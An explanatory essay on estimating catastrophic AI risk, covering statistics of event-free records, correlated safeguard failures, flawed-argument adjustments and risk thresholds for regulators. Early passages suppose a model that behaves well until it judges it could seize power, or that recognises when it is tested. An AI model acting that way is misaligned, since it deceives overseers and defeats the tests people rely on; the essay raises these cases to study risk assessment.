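If an event happens at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which is 5% when λ is about 3/T. Someone who has observed T years without an event can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/T.

Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If no AI catastrophe has happened in that time, the record shows that the rate is below 0.75 a year. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ a year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁵ a year, the British limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths, would take 300,000 years.

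Industry shortens the wait by pooling experience. If 10,000 similar tanks run for 30 years, they provide 300,000 tank-years of evidence. A million copies of an AI model do not provide a million independent trials, because they share its faults. If the model would try to seize power only when it judged it could succeed, all the copies might behave well until then.

The same rule applies to safety tests. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get forbidden help from a model and all fail. The true success rate could still be up to 3 in 10,000, so as many as 300 of a million similar attempts by the public could succeed. Real attackers may also try methods the testers did not think of.

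Breaking a catastrophe into steps makes each step easier to test. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, each with a probability of 1%, then 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure are enough to support those figures, and multiplying them gives one in a million. But multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause defeats all three, such as a model that recognises when it is being tested, the probability of disaster could be close to 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

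### When the argument itself is wrong

An analyst who does every calculation correctly may still be relying on a mistaken theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when the calculated risk is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk.

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹ a year. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis rests on a flawed argument, and in that case the probability would be 10⁻⁴. The overall probability is:

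0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This total is about 100 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Better engineering that reduced the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would leave the total at about 10⁻⁷. To lower the total, the analyst would have to make a flaw less likely, for instance by finding a second argument that rests on different assumptions.

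Putting the chance of a flaw in the calculation at one in 1,000 would be optimistic for AI, because the methods above can give very different estimates. If the chance were one in ten, and the risk given a flaw were 10⁻³ a year, the total risk would be at least 10⁻⁴ a year. A calculation with that chance of a flaw could not show that a developer met a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, however low its result. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study made a similar complaint about its stated uncertainties, although they had operating reactors to learn from.

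A strict limit is still useful. If a developer's estimate is above the limit, accounting for the chance of a flaw would rarely bring the total below it. It is therefore easier to show convincingly that a risk exceeds a low limit than that it falls below one.

### Using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that risk estimates for AI were too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a developer may train or release a model. They proposed that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Developers could also compare risk estimates with the risk threshold directly, as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the developer might inform the board or the regulator, or run further tests.

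A developer could use Righetti's model to convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator lets AI add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises graduates' success rate in the laboratory by 10 points and the risk by 0.9 points. If the risk rises in proportion to the success rate, the capability threshold is an increase of about 1.1 points in that rate. If AI helped only those graduates and made none of them more willing to attack, the threshold would be about 3 points.

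Either threshold would be hard to test. A trial with about 85 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 11%. The trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, all working in a laboratory for up to three months.

Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections to risk thresholds, the main one being that the risk is hard to estimate. They note that there is little data, and that developers know what their models can do and how people use them while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in a country's defences, so neither can make a good estimate alone. They recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than disasters.

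Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developers cannot foresee all the consequences or be responsible for them. The paper answers that regulators should specify which effects count. According to the paper, the case for thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause great harm and no other company downstream could be held accountable.

It is also hard to agree on how much risk is acceptable, because this involves placing a value on human lives and future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already make this choice implicitly every time they release a model.

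The remaining objection is that a threshold fixed in advance keeps a developer from relaxing its standards later but also gives it a reason to find a lower risk. In a model with many factors, small adjustments are enough to do this. If an analyst lowered four of Righetti's inputs by 30% each (the share of people able to make a virus, the share who avoid being stopped, the share who try, and the chance that an epidemic starts), the frequency with AI would fall from 1.05% to 0.25% a year. Each change would be small compared with the disagreement among experts.

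Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total. They also want regulators to check the estimates and to require more assessors from outside the company. Separate assessors would help less if the developer chose them all, because they might all be biased in the same direction.

Since 2024, researchers have published the kind of models that the proposal needs. Righetti links a measurable ability to deaths, and Murray and colleagues link benchmark scores to damage. Developers can now at least check whether a capability threshold for these harms is set at roughly the right level. None of these models allows a similar check for loss of human control. Murray and colleagues also observed in late 2025 that developers typically still did not measure how much risk remained after adding safeguards.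 Developers therefore still have reason to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but they have less reason than before to leave risk unestimated.

### Which estimate to compare with the limit

When the estimate is a wide range, the regulator has to choose which part of it must be below the limit. The table compares three choices for Righetti's AI scenario and for the flawed-argument example above. The first mean depends on the assumption that the estimate has a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic axis.

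| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic in Righetti's AI scenario (per year) | 1.05% | About 2.6% | 12.75% |
| Catastrophe, with a one in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument (per year) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The median is the least suitable, because it stays the same however bad the pessimistic half of the range is. Righetti's headline figure for the AI scenario, 14,000 expected deaths a year, is a median, although "expected deaths" normally means the mean. The figure's range of 1,200 to 305,000 implies a mean of nearly 60,000 if the distribution is log-normal.

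A regulator that wants to limit expected harm should use the mean, but the mean can depend so heavily on a few pessimistic answers that excluding one expert could change whether the estimated F-N curve exceeds the limit. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

If the regulator requires the 95th percentile to be below the limit, the developer has to allow for its own uncertainty. It can pass by reducing the risk or by doing research that narrows the range. However, the regulator has to justify choosing 95% over 90% or 99%, and the developer may report a narrower range without the research to support it. A worse problem is that the test would miss the possible flaw in the second row of the table, which accounts for almost all of the risk. The flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of being present, which puts it beyond the 95th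 percentile. The mean is therefore the safer choice for the most extreme outcomes.

None of these choices corrects a biased estimate, so independent review is needed. Righetti paid six specialists and five generalist forecasters to review the model and enter their own numbers. Their median for the risk with AI was 0.6% a year, compared with Righetti's 1%. Some reviewers' ranges for individual inputs did not overlap, and readers could learn more about the uncertainty from that than from the similar medians.

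But the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning before giving their own, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have influenced them. A regulator could instead ask a second team to build its own model before it sees the developer's. This would cost more, but reviewers who start from the developer's model are less likely to notice an attack that it leaves out.
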